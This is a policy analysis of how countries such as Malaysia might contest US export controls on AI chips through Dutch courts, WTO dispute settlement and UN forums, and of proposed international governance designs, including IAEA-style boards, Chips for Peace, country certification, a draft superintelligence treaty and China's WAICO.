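A Malaysian data-centre company has no such ally against the rule that hurts it most, the licence requirement from which American cloud companies are exempt. Nvidia has reason to oppose a complete ban, because it loses money if nobody builds in Johor. But if the requirement leads Google to build there and the Malaysian company to give up, Nvidia still sells the chips. The American cloud companies are the best placed in Washington to get the requirement changed, and they might have lobbied against it if they were not exempt.

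### The Netherlands

Dutch courts have more scope to review export control decisions than American courts do. The government decides on licences and is accountable to parliament for those decisions. In March 2023 the trade minister announced the planned restrictions on chipmaking equipment in a letter to parliament. Members could question her or withdraw their confidence in her, but they did not vote on the details of the measure. An exporter whose application fails can lodge an objection with the government and then go to court under ordinary administrative law, because no exemption like the American one prevents it.

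Dutch courts have also heard cases brought on behalf of foreigners. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued to stop the export of F-35 fighter aircraft parts to Israel, arguing that the parts might be used to violate humanitarian law in Gaza. In February 2024 an appeals court ordered the government to end the exports within seven days. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the decision belonged to the government, but gave it six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the ban in place in the meantime. The law on weapons parts is stricter than the law on chipmaking machines, but the case shows that a court can make a government reconsider an export decision without taking the decision itself.

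It also shows that a court, like Congress, can push towards tighter controls, so a buyer cannot count on a Dutch judge's support. Under the MATCH Act, winning in the Netherlands might not be enough. If a Dutch court made the Dutch government reconsider and ASML received a Dutch licence to service a restricted machine in Shanghai, the company would still need permission from the US government.

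## Recourse between states

Malaysia can't ask an American court to review the five-country list, but it could take the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which both belong. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), covers exports as well as imports, and any member may complain that another has broken it. Malaysia could win there, but it would have great difficulty getting the United States to act on the result. Shivam Kumar argues in Völkerrechtsblog that a restricted country has no international forum in which to contest its classification, which slightly overstates the problem.

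### A complaint by Malaysia

Suppose Malaysia decides to complain. It first asks the United States for consultations, which are private talks. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, Malaysia can ask for a panel, usually three trade specialists who hear both sides and write a report. The United States can delay the panel by one meeting but can't prevent it.

Malaysia would probably rely on three articles of the GATT:

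- Article XI forbids members to restrict exports by anything other than duties, taxes or charges, and it mentions export licences by name.
- Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to the same goods bound for every other member. An American seller can ship H100s to a French company in France without a licence, but not to a Malaysian company in Malaysia.
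- Article XIII applies the same idea to restrictions. A member may not restrict exports of a product to one member unless it similarly restricts them to all other countries.

Malaysia might not have to wait for BIS to refuse a licence before bringing a complaint. In 1988, a panel found that Japan's delays of up to three months in issuing some export licences for semiconductors were themselves restrictions under Article XI. Malaysia could cite that finding if the United States argued that a licence requirement restricts nothing when BIS approves most applications.

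The complaint would be harder to make against an American restriction on a shipment from Taiwan, because panels usually deal with states that restrict trade across their own borders, and it is uncertain whether Article XI covers this case. The exemption for American-headquartered companies, which Malaysian operators probably resent most, is also hard to challenge under Article I, which compares the countries goods are going to, not who owns the companies buying them.

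The country list looks open to legal challenge. In 2018 the United States put duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, then exempted a few countries, including Australia and Brazil. WTO (2022), the panel report on China's complaint, found that the exemptions broke Article I of the GATT. Norway won a similar case and also showed that American import quotas broke Article XI (Raja, 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*). A panel would probably find that licensing chips for five countries and not for France breaks the GATT too, unless an exception applies.

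### Who judges a security claim

The United States would rely on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action:

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment; or
- is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

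The United States maintains that it alone decides whether an action qualifies for the WTO's security exception. In its 2022 submission, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, the Office of the US Trade Representative argues from the exception's words "which it considers" that WTO members never agreed to let anyone review how they use this right. There is also a practical argument for this position, since a panel of three trade specialists may not see the intelligence behind a control and won't have to answer to voters if they wrongly strike it down.

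Both sides can cite the treaty's history. A 1946 American draft would have let some disputes about security measures go to the International Court of Justice, but negotiators deleted that clause in 1947.

A panel first ruled on the question in 2019. Russia had barred Ukrainian goods from crossing directly into Russia on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and made traffic detour through Belarus. Russia argued that no panel could question a measure once a government had invoked Article XXI, and the United States also argued that the panel could not rule on the matter. The WTO panel disagreed with both of them. It read the exception as follows:

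1. The panel decides whether one of the listed situations exists. If a member could decide that too, the list would limit nothing.
2. An emergency means armed conflict, latent conflict, a serious crisis or general instability. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't count.
3. Each member defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith, so it can't simply relabel a commercial interest. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
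4. The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests. If it is, the member alone decides whether it is necessary.

Russia then won, although it had said little about the emergency. It described the emergency as a hypothetical and cited a Ukrainian report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this sufficient because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict. The panel also thought it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can apparently rely on an emergency it caused.

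Some governments that took part as third parties now have a different interest in how much panels defer to members. Singapore told the panel that judging an emergency was "inherently subjective" and asked it to defer heavily to the member concerned. Seven years later, BIS named Singapore as a high diversion risk, and a panel that deferred as Singapore had asked would give it little help. The European Union wanted panels to check whether a member had properly considered the interests of third parties. Such a check would have been valuable to Malaysia, but the panel did not require one and let Russia decide what was necessary.

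### The American defence fails twice

The 2022 panels rejected the United States' use of the exception. In the steel cases, the United States had linked its security to a healthy domestic industry, which it said cheap imports and worldwide overcapacity were weakening. The panels accepted that governments were worried about overcapacity but did not find an emergency in international relations.

The origin-marking case was closer to a real security dispute. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to be marked as coming from China. The WTO panel described relations between states as a range from friendly to completely broken off, and defined an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown. It noted that the United States still had agreements with Hong Kong on taxation, parcels and air services. The panel concluded that the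 United States had not demonstrated an emergency, although the European Union had seen significant signs of one (WTO 2022).

The emergency clause would be a risky defence for chip controls. The United States could point to its rivalry with China, since the emergency need not involve Malaysia. But the two powers still trade on a large scale, and since January BIS has been willing to consider licensing H200 sales to China itself. Both facts would make it awkward to tell a panel that relations with China had nearly broken down.

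The clause on military supplies would serve the United States better, because it requires no emergency. Chips smuggled through Malaysia could indirectly supply China's armed forces. Malaysia would reply that the licence requirement also covers hospitals, and that a data centre in Johor renting computing power to an online shop does not supply an army. The 2019 and 2022 rulings were all decided under the emergency clause, so they give little guidance on how a panel would apply the military supplies clause.

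Even if the exemption for American companies broke no rule on equal treatment, Malaysia could cite it as evidence that the United States was using security as a pretext to protect its cloud industry. The United States could answer that it can inspect American companies more easily. That answer is plausible, and the 2019 panel required no more than plausibility.

The Article also lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so BIS could protect an informant inside a smuggling network. But the United States would have to prove that the clause it relied on applied, and it might lose if it gave no explanation. A complaint would therefore give the United States a reason to tell Malaysia more than BIS has published, if it cared about winning. In the origin-marking case, the United States defended its claim of an emergency only when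 the panel asked.

### What a ruling could achieve

WTO members adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or all members agree not to adopt it. After adoption, the losing government has to comply, and if it doesn't, the winner can ask permission to retaliate. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, whose seven seats are all empty because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the report from taking legal effect by appealing.

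Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed a ruling on clean-energy tax credits to the WTO's Appellate Body while blocking appointments to it. At a meeting on February 24, it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats, for the 95th time. The count has since reached 100, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States maintains that members have not dealt with its fundamental concerns about how the WTO settles disputes. A change of president may not end the blockade. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, points out that President Biden continued the one President Trump had begun.

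The United States appealed the steel rulings too. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal*, a law firm's alert, concludes that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely. Washington also said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI from WTO members, which would require a three-quarters majority. USTR (2022) had already announced that the duties would stay and that the country would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". The United States also kept the marking requirement, according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*. Malaysia should expect the same response to a ruling on chips.

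Some members, including China, Brazil, Singapore and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves in place of the missing appeals. The United States has not joined them.

Even with a working Appellate Body, small countries could not retaliate very effectively. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. Closing the islands' small market to American goods would hardly have hurt the United States, so the arbitrators let the country suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. The United States never opened its gambling market as Antigua had asked.

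A complaint would take a year or more and might annoy an administration that is deciding whether Malaysia tolerates evasion. But a ruling would still put a reasoned judgement by outsiders on the public record, which Malaysian ministers could use in negotiations and other governments could cite. Brazil evidently sees some value in the procedure, although its dispute is about additional American duties, not chips. WTO members considered its request for a panel on November 24, five days after the chip rule took effect, as described in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

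A simpler option is for Malaysia to ask the United States in a WTO meeting to explain the five-country list. It could base the request on a 1982 decision in which GATT members agreed that governments using the security exception should inform the others as fully as possible. Members also acknowledged that affected third parties have interests that deserve consideration. Malaysia could not use the decision to compel an answer, but the United States did accept the standard.

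### China's complaint of 2022

On December 12, 2022, two months after BIS introduced the chip controls, China challenged them at the WTO by requesting consultations (case DS615). *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* quotes China's commerce ministry as calling legal action "a necessary way to address our concerns". China relied on Articles I and XI of the GATT, on Article X, which requires governments to publish trade rules and apply them impartially, and on agreements covering investment, patents and services.

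Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its companies' 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. The American ambassador to the WTO agreed but added that national security issues are not "susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement" (Pagán, 2023). Joining lets a government take part in the talks without filing its own complaint. However, the country accused in the complaint has to agree, and a small buyer of chips would find it harder than Taiwan did to show a substantial trade interest.

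The case has gone no further in public. USTR's docket, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending, and the last entries are the February 9, 2023 replies to Taiwan and Russia. Kumar wrote in June 2026 that no panel had yet applied the GATT to controls on AI chips.

China could have asked for a panel in early 2023. It may have decided that a ruling would be pointless if the United States could leave it unresolved by appealing. It may also not want a strict ruling against American chip controls. China restricts exports for security reasons too, and such a ruling could help Japan or the European Union challenge its controls on minerals. In the Russian case, China was among the governments that wanted members to have wide discretion in defining their security interests.

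### Votes and talks at the United Nations

Malaysia and the United States each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. China has used the Assembly to argue against technology controls in general since 2021, when it sponsored a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution urged governments to lift undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes and asked the Secretary-General to collect members' views.

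The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China argued that some governments were stretching the idea of national security to deny developing countries technology they needed. The United States and its allies replied that export controls make peaceful trade possible by giving suppliers confidence that buyers won't misuse the technology, and that the resolution could weaken existing non-proliferation arrangements. The Assembly adopted a follow-up in 2022.

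Those votes are weaker support for excluded countries than they seem. The 78 supporters were fewer than half of the UN's 193 members, and the first resolution came ten months before BIS restricted AI chips. Its sponsor also had an interest in weakening controls aimed at its armed forces. A government could vote against the resolution and still think Thailand deserved an explanation.

In July 2024 China sponsored a different resolution, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. It called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support. The United States could accept that wording because it didn't single out export controls or require any government to change them. Assembly resolutions of this kind also don't bind members, so BIS doesn't have to change its licensing when a government quotes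 one in a request for chips.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other participants discuss AI policy, and planned its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The agenda includes the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, so access to computing power fits within it. But the forum's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, and the United States justifies chip controls on military grounds. The meeting's formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, who can record a complaint about chips but can't require BIS to answer it. In September 2025 a White House official also told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

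### Rare earths and retaliation

China has gained more by threatening American industry than from its WTO complaint or its resolutions. Chinese plants refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, which magnet makers need. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Within weeks, Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant because it was short of magnets, and the Japanese carmaker Suzuki halted production of its Swift.

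The controls China announced that October went much further. They borrowed from the American model and were close to a Chinese foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export some products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed applications connected with the most advanced chips case by case. The controls threatened the factories on which American chip designers depend.

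Within a month, the two countries agreed to suspend both these controls and the American Affiliates Rule. Both sides had something to lose, so China did not simply dictate the result. But BIS had issued the Affiliates Rule only weeks earlier and is very unlikely to have suspended it so soon without pressure from China.

An earlier dispute about the same metals helps in judging whether this was accountability. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about Chinese export quotas on rare earths. China defended the quotas as conservation measures, but the panel and the Appellate Body rejected that defence in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the following year. Both sides had agreed to the rules, China had to justify itself in public, and it faced authorised retaliation if it ignored the ruling.

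The 2025 bargain relied only on retaliation. Nobody had to show whether the Affiliates Rule prevented diversion or whether China's controls protected its security. If the rule was justified, China's pressure led to the suspension of a good control, and if it was unjustified, the deal did nothing to stop BIS from issuing another like it. By Grant and Keohane's definition this is power, though power can sometimes correct an abuse that no court will hear. The suspension also helped third-country companies that the rule would have restricted because listed companies owned them.

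Retaliation also hurts bystanders in the same way as the controls that provoked it. Suzuki had no part in American tariff policy, and Japan had no more say in China's rare-earth licensing than Malaysia has in American chip licensing. If more suppliers of essential goods followed China's example, small countries would face several sets of foreign rules instead of one.

Malaysia has a little leverage, since it packages and tests roughly 13 per cent of the world's chips. It could in theory hold up shipments to American companies until BIS explained the list. But those companies could move their work to Vietnam or the Philippines, and Malaysia would lose jobs and much of its export income long before the United States ran short of chips. Such a threat is credible only if buyers can't soon get the product elsewhere and the government can withstand the losses from withholding it.

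The country whose university wants 64 chips for flood forecasts has no such product. It can file a WTO complaint, vote in the General Assembly and speak at the Global Dialogue. It has the same formal standing in these forums as much larger states, but it cannot use any of them to make BIS respond.

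## Designs for giving more states a say

That country has no right to an answer from BIS today. Creating one would require a new institution or a new legal duty on BIS. Governments have tried both approaches with other dangerous goods. Their record shows that a country can gain access to a technology without getting a vote on the rules, or can get a vote that gives it little power.

### CoCom, nuclear suppliers and the IAEA

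From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had no treaty, met in secret and had 17 members by the end. If a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed machine to Moscow, any member could block the sale. The larger Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, publishes its lists, but its members can only object to each other's sales, not veto them.

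Shivam Kumar, in Völkerrechtsblog, counts the change as progress because more states took part and the countries affected could see the basis for the controls. The change also made the rules easier to ignore. But CoCom, a small group of allies with a veto, didn't prevent every violation either. In the early 1980s, two companies from member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment under false descriptions. American officials believed the equipment helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

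The Nuclear Suppliers Group more closely resembles a chip club, because its members sell a technology and first met in response to one buyer's actions. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions of sale. From 1992 the group generally refused exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, which shut India out.

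In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India, which let it buy reactors and uranium. India had promised to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It applied to join the group in 2016 but has not been admitted, mainly because China insists that members must have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India can therefore buy the goods but has no vote on the rules. Its large market and American support helped it win the exemption. Pakistan, which has neither signed the treaty nor received an exemption, would find India's route hard to copy, and so would most countries that want chips.

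The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gives buyers as well as suppliers a part in decisions. Its statute fills the 35 seats on its Board of Governors in two ways:

- The outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials. It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions that the ten don't cover. In practice this fills 13 seats.
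- The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, and the Middle East and South Asia two. South East Asia and the Pacific gets one, as does the Far East, and the last two rotate among regions.

The board takes most decisions by simple majority, so no country has a veto. Kumar objects that the nuclear-armed states sit on it permanently. The statute reserves no permanent seats, but the board designates the largest nuclear powers as "most advanced" year after year, which has much the same effect. The formula is also difficult to change. Members approved an enlargement to 43 seats in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

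A chip authority with the same formula would probably designate the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China. Brazil might get a seat as the most advanced country in Latin America, and a country with no chip industry could still win election from its region.

The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites for the NPT, which combines restraint with access to technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its parties to help each other obtain it, while the nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain poorly, and Kumar points out that nobody inspects those powers' existing arsenals in the same way. But 191 states have joined, which suggests that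 countries accept restraint much more easily when they get something in return. The United States expects restraint from Malaysia under its chip controls without promising it anything in particular.

### Reforms that need no treaty

Kumar's own proposal is modest. It calls for public criteria, a role for affected states in setting them, and some form of review. The United States could do most of this alone, and other countries would not have to join anything. BIS would still decide, but it would explain each listing and hear from the government concerned. To avoid a rush of orders before a listing, it could publish the criteria well in advance without revealing the date of any listing.

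Independent review is harder to arrange, because the reviewer needs to see secret evidence. The United Nations has faced this problem with its sanctions on suspected supporters of al-Qaida. For years the Security Council froze people's assets without telling them why or letting them appeal. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because nobody had given him the evidence or a chance to answer it. European governments then risked having to choose between their courts and the Security Council. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson, and it strengthened the office in 2011. The procedure is:

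1. A listed person or organisation asks the ombudsperson for removal.
2. The ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, some of which have agreed to share classified material.
3. Over about two more months, the ombudsperson questions the petitioner, passes on the answers and writes a report with a recommendation.
4. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it. A member that disagrees can instead refer the case to the Security Council.

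Kadi came off the list in 2012, and most petitioners whose cases the office has completed have come off it too. The office's strength comes from the last step, which puts the burden on those who want to keep a name on the list, whereas the American Entity List puts it on those who want a name removed.

The UN ombudsperson deals with people and organisations, but a similar office could review the listing of a country. It could read BIS's file on Malaysia, ask Malaysian customs about the missing servers, and report whether the evidence still supported the listing, without naming informants. Malaysia would stay on the list during the review, so a mistaken complaint would not allow any chips to be exported. The office's independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss the ombudsperson. Malaysia would have little reason to trust the findings if the US commerce secretary could dismiss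 the ombudsperson, but more reason if the United States made the appointment jointly with Japan and the Netherlands.

An ombudsperson could correct mistakes but would not give Malaysia a vote or more chips, which is why this reform is the easiest for Washington to accept.

### Chips for Peace

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes the nuclear bargain as a loose model. Members would make three commitments:

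- regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes;
- share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
- keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because, according to O'Keefe, they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most states willing to accept the package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and warns that the scheme would be much weaker if China stayed out and built its own chip industry.

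Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would negotiate standards together and then write them into their own laws. Other members and inspectors from a central organisation would check whether each country complied. A country that did not could be expelled and lose its access to advanced chips and AI software. O'Keefe describes no appeal against expulsion. At first the export controls might resemble a new CoCom, but O'Keefe suggests allies may want formal procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

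The proposal is most generous to developing countries in how it shares benefits. O'Keefe accepts that the IAEA's programmes have disappointed some of them, and wants likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. They could choose among subsidised AI models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing time, training and cash. But members would also have to ensure that a country could not take the benefits and leave. They could cut off computing time at once, but would find it hard to recover chips they had already delivered. The university that forecasts floods might therefore get its forecasts sooner than it would by saving for 64 chips, but it would depend on the club's continued goodwill.

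### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its government enforced minimum standards on civilian AI. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export chips to them.

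The scheme could also make these bans a condition of certification. Governments normally prefer to let others bear the cost of cutting off trade. Under this condition, South Korea, for example, could lose its own certificate if it kept selling chips to an uncertified country, so it would have a reason to enforce the ban. But if the organisation wrongly left a country uncertified, dozens of governments would have to stop selling chips to it at once. A good appeal procedure would therefore matter more than it does under BIS's rules.

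Trager and colleagues want the board to include countries with leading AI industries, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. They also want procedures that keep members from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. A small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, so a poor country would not fail merely because it couldn't afford inspectors.

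One of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries that fall short. It put South Africa on the list in February 2023 and gave it a plan of 22 actions. South Africa completed them, inspectors visited, and the country came off the list in October 2025. Although the listing was unwelcome, South African officials knew what they had to do, unlike Brazil's.

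A country can regulate AI developers well and still have customs officers who miss smuggled servers. A certificate would need to cover both developer regulation and customs enforcement before BIS could sensibly rely on it for chip controls.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, fears that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop governments and companies from building superintelligence until they could do so safely.

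An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if all its members agreed, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the controls. The council might later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, and it could invite others to join its discussions and see sensitive information. Any state could presumably join the treaty, since the drafters aim for global participation, but most would have no vote on the council.

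Parties could use existing AI and run approved projects under supervision. Non-parties could not own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. The limits are low. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a university with 64 H100s, each performing 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the sum is:

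64 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about six months

The university would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, a size its chips could reach in under two days at full speed. In six months, they could reach the size that the treaty bans. The treaty would therefore require supervision of a buyer too small for BIS to worry about. The drafters plan exceptions for safe, specialised uses, and flood forecasting might well qualify.

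Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the treaty can change faster if fewer governments must agree. They defend denying chips to outsiders by arguing that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, people in a non-party state gain protection worth far more than the chips they lose. Letting two governments decide which computers everyone else may own is much harder to justify if the danger is smaller. The draft includes a process for settling disputes between parties, partly to avoid unnecessary action against suspected violators.

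### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in offering votes. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The first signatories included Russia, Serbia, Brazil, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Indonesia also signed, so the signatories included at least two of the five countries that BIS listed in November. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

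The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At a briefing covered by Yicai's *外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify and counted 38 founding members.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the treaty article by article. Any state may apply, and the treaty sets no criteria, but WAICO's Council, on which all members sit, must approve each application. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision that China opposed. Magliveras warns that WAICO could also begin work with only three members, which would hardly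 make it an international organisation.

These votes do not extend to chips. WAICO's treaty limits it to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as training, sharing technology, coordinating standards and matching members' needs with what others can supply. It can't license exports of Nvidia chips, and a vote on its Council gives Brazil no say over China's export controls on rare earths. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO and American export controls as two paths for governing AI. But WAICO is hardly an alternative for a country that needs chips this year, unless China starts supplying large numbers of its own chips through it. A researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

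WAICO could still help its members agree on what a fair chip rule would contain and propose it jointly to the US government, although US officials would be suspicious of a proposal drafted in Shanghai.

### The designs compared

| Design | Participation | Stated criteria | Reasons | Review | Benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms without a treaty | A hearing, but no vote | Published grounds for listing | Grounds given for each country | Independent ombudsperson | Fewer mistakes and clearer ways off the list |
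| Chips for Peace | Members negotiate standards; recipients help design benefits | Three commitments; unclear whether only democracies qualify | Findings from inspectors and other members | Checks on compliance; no appeal described for expelled states | AI services, training or cash if they join; no advanced chips if they don't |
| Certification | Board with leading and other AI states, experts and civil society | Minimum standards for regulating AI | Results judged against those standards | Procedures to prevent political misuse | Monitoring help and open markets if certified; possible loss of both chips and markets if not |
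| Superintelligence treaty | The United States and China decide; others by invitation | Numerical limits on chips and training | Invited states may see sensitive information | Dispute process for parties | Protection from superintelligence; supervised chips only for parties |
| WAICO | Every member votes | None for admission | Makes no chip decisions | Makes no chip decisions | Training and cooperation, but no American chips |

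WAICO would rank first on votes alone, though it controls no chips. The reforms without a treaty offer no votes, but they do best at providing reasons for decisions and review of them, which Malaysia and Brazil now lack. These reforms are weakest on benefits, and Chips for Peace offers the most benefits to a poor country that joins.

### What more members add and cost

Controls work better when more countries enforce them. If four of five smuggling routes close, much of the traffic can move to the fifth. BIS needs Malaysian customs officers to open containers in Port Klang because it can't do so itself. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that if only the United States and China stopped developing superintelligence, the next country might catch up within a couple of years.

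It is less certain that governments enforce rules better when they have a say in them, and nobody has tested this with chips. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with a rule it had no part in writing, but a government can formally comply while doing very little to enforce a rule. Officials who regard a rule as someone else's may check the paperwork without opening the container. The Kadi case gives firmer evidence that unfair procedure can weaken enforcement, because a court in a friendly jurisdiction refused to apply sanctions that its own governments supported.

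The costs of a wider circle depend heavily on how it makes decisions. Suppose each member objects to one proposal in 20, independently of the others, and each has a veto. The chance that a proposal passes is:

- with 4 members, 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent;
- with 42 members, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, 0.95⁴², or about 12 per cent.

If a two-thirds vote of the 42 members were enough, nearly every proposal would pass. Real governments object in blocs, so the exact figures don't matter, but most of the deadlock comes from the veto rather than the number of members.

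Voting rules don't prevent leaks. If each government that reads a secret file has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 8 per cent with four readers and 57 per cent with 42. A wide membership can therefore vote on general rules but shouldn't read the evidence on particular smugglers. An ombudsperson or a small group of inspectors could read it and report their conclusions.

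If every state had an equal vote and the majority decided, buyers would outnumber suppliers and could vote the controls away. The United States would then leave, taking most of the technology with it. Votes could instead be weighted, or decisions could require special majorities. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists both among the main options. For example, the fund that helps developing countries replace chemicals harmful to the ozone layer has a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group.

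With chips, such a rule would stop buyers from abolishing a control, or suppliers from extending one, without some support from the other side. The default would also matter a great deal, because it would decide the outcome when the two sides disagree. Suppliers could keep a control by withholding their votes if it stays in force until both groups vote to end it, while buyers could end it the same way if it lapses unless both groups renew it. The superintelligence draft has a useful compromise for urgent cases. The head of its technical body can tighten certain limits immediately when delay would threaten security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under a similar rule, BIS could list a country just as quickly and would then have a month to persuade the other members.

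Starting with a few states and admitting others later, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would avoid some of the early deadlock. Such groups can grow quickly when their members want them to. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But latecomers have to accept rules that others wrote, and a single member can block an applicant for years, as India's ten-year wait shows. The founders could prevent such vetoes by publishing the conditions for entry at the start and letting a majority admit any state that meets them.

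Regional seats would keep the number of delegations manageable. The African Union has 55 members, and Okolo and Raji report that its executive council endorsed a common AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy isn't binding, and members such as Nigeria and Lesotho may want different things from a chip rule. But one African delegation with a vote would probably achieve more than 55 governments filing separate comments with BIS.

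### Who would write the criteria?

Kumar himself raises the most serious objection to his proposal, which is that transparent criteria would still sort countries into favoured and restricted groups. States with more technology would also have more influence over which criteria counted as principled.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. This criterion is public, precise and the same for everyone, yet it permanently favours five countries, two of which led the drafting. A chip authority could do the same by requiring "effective export controls" and defining them as whatever the American and Dutch customs services already do. A poor country might meet every real security need and still fail the test because it lacked an expensive computer system.

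Kumar replies that an imperfect arrangement can still improve on the one before it, as Wassenaar did on CoCom. That is true, but an unfair rule can become harder to remove once it looks principled. Countries that signed the NPT, for example, gave the nuclear powers' special status a legal basis it had lacked.

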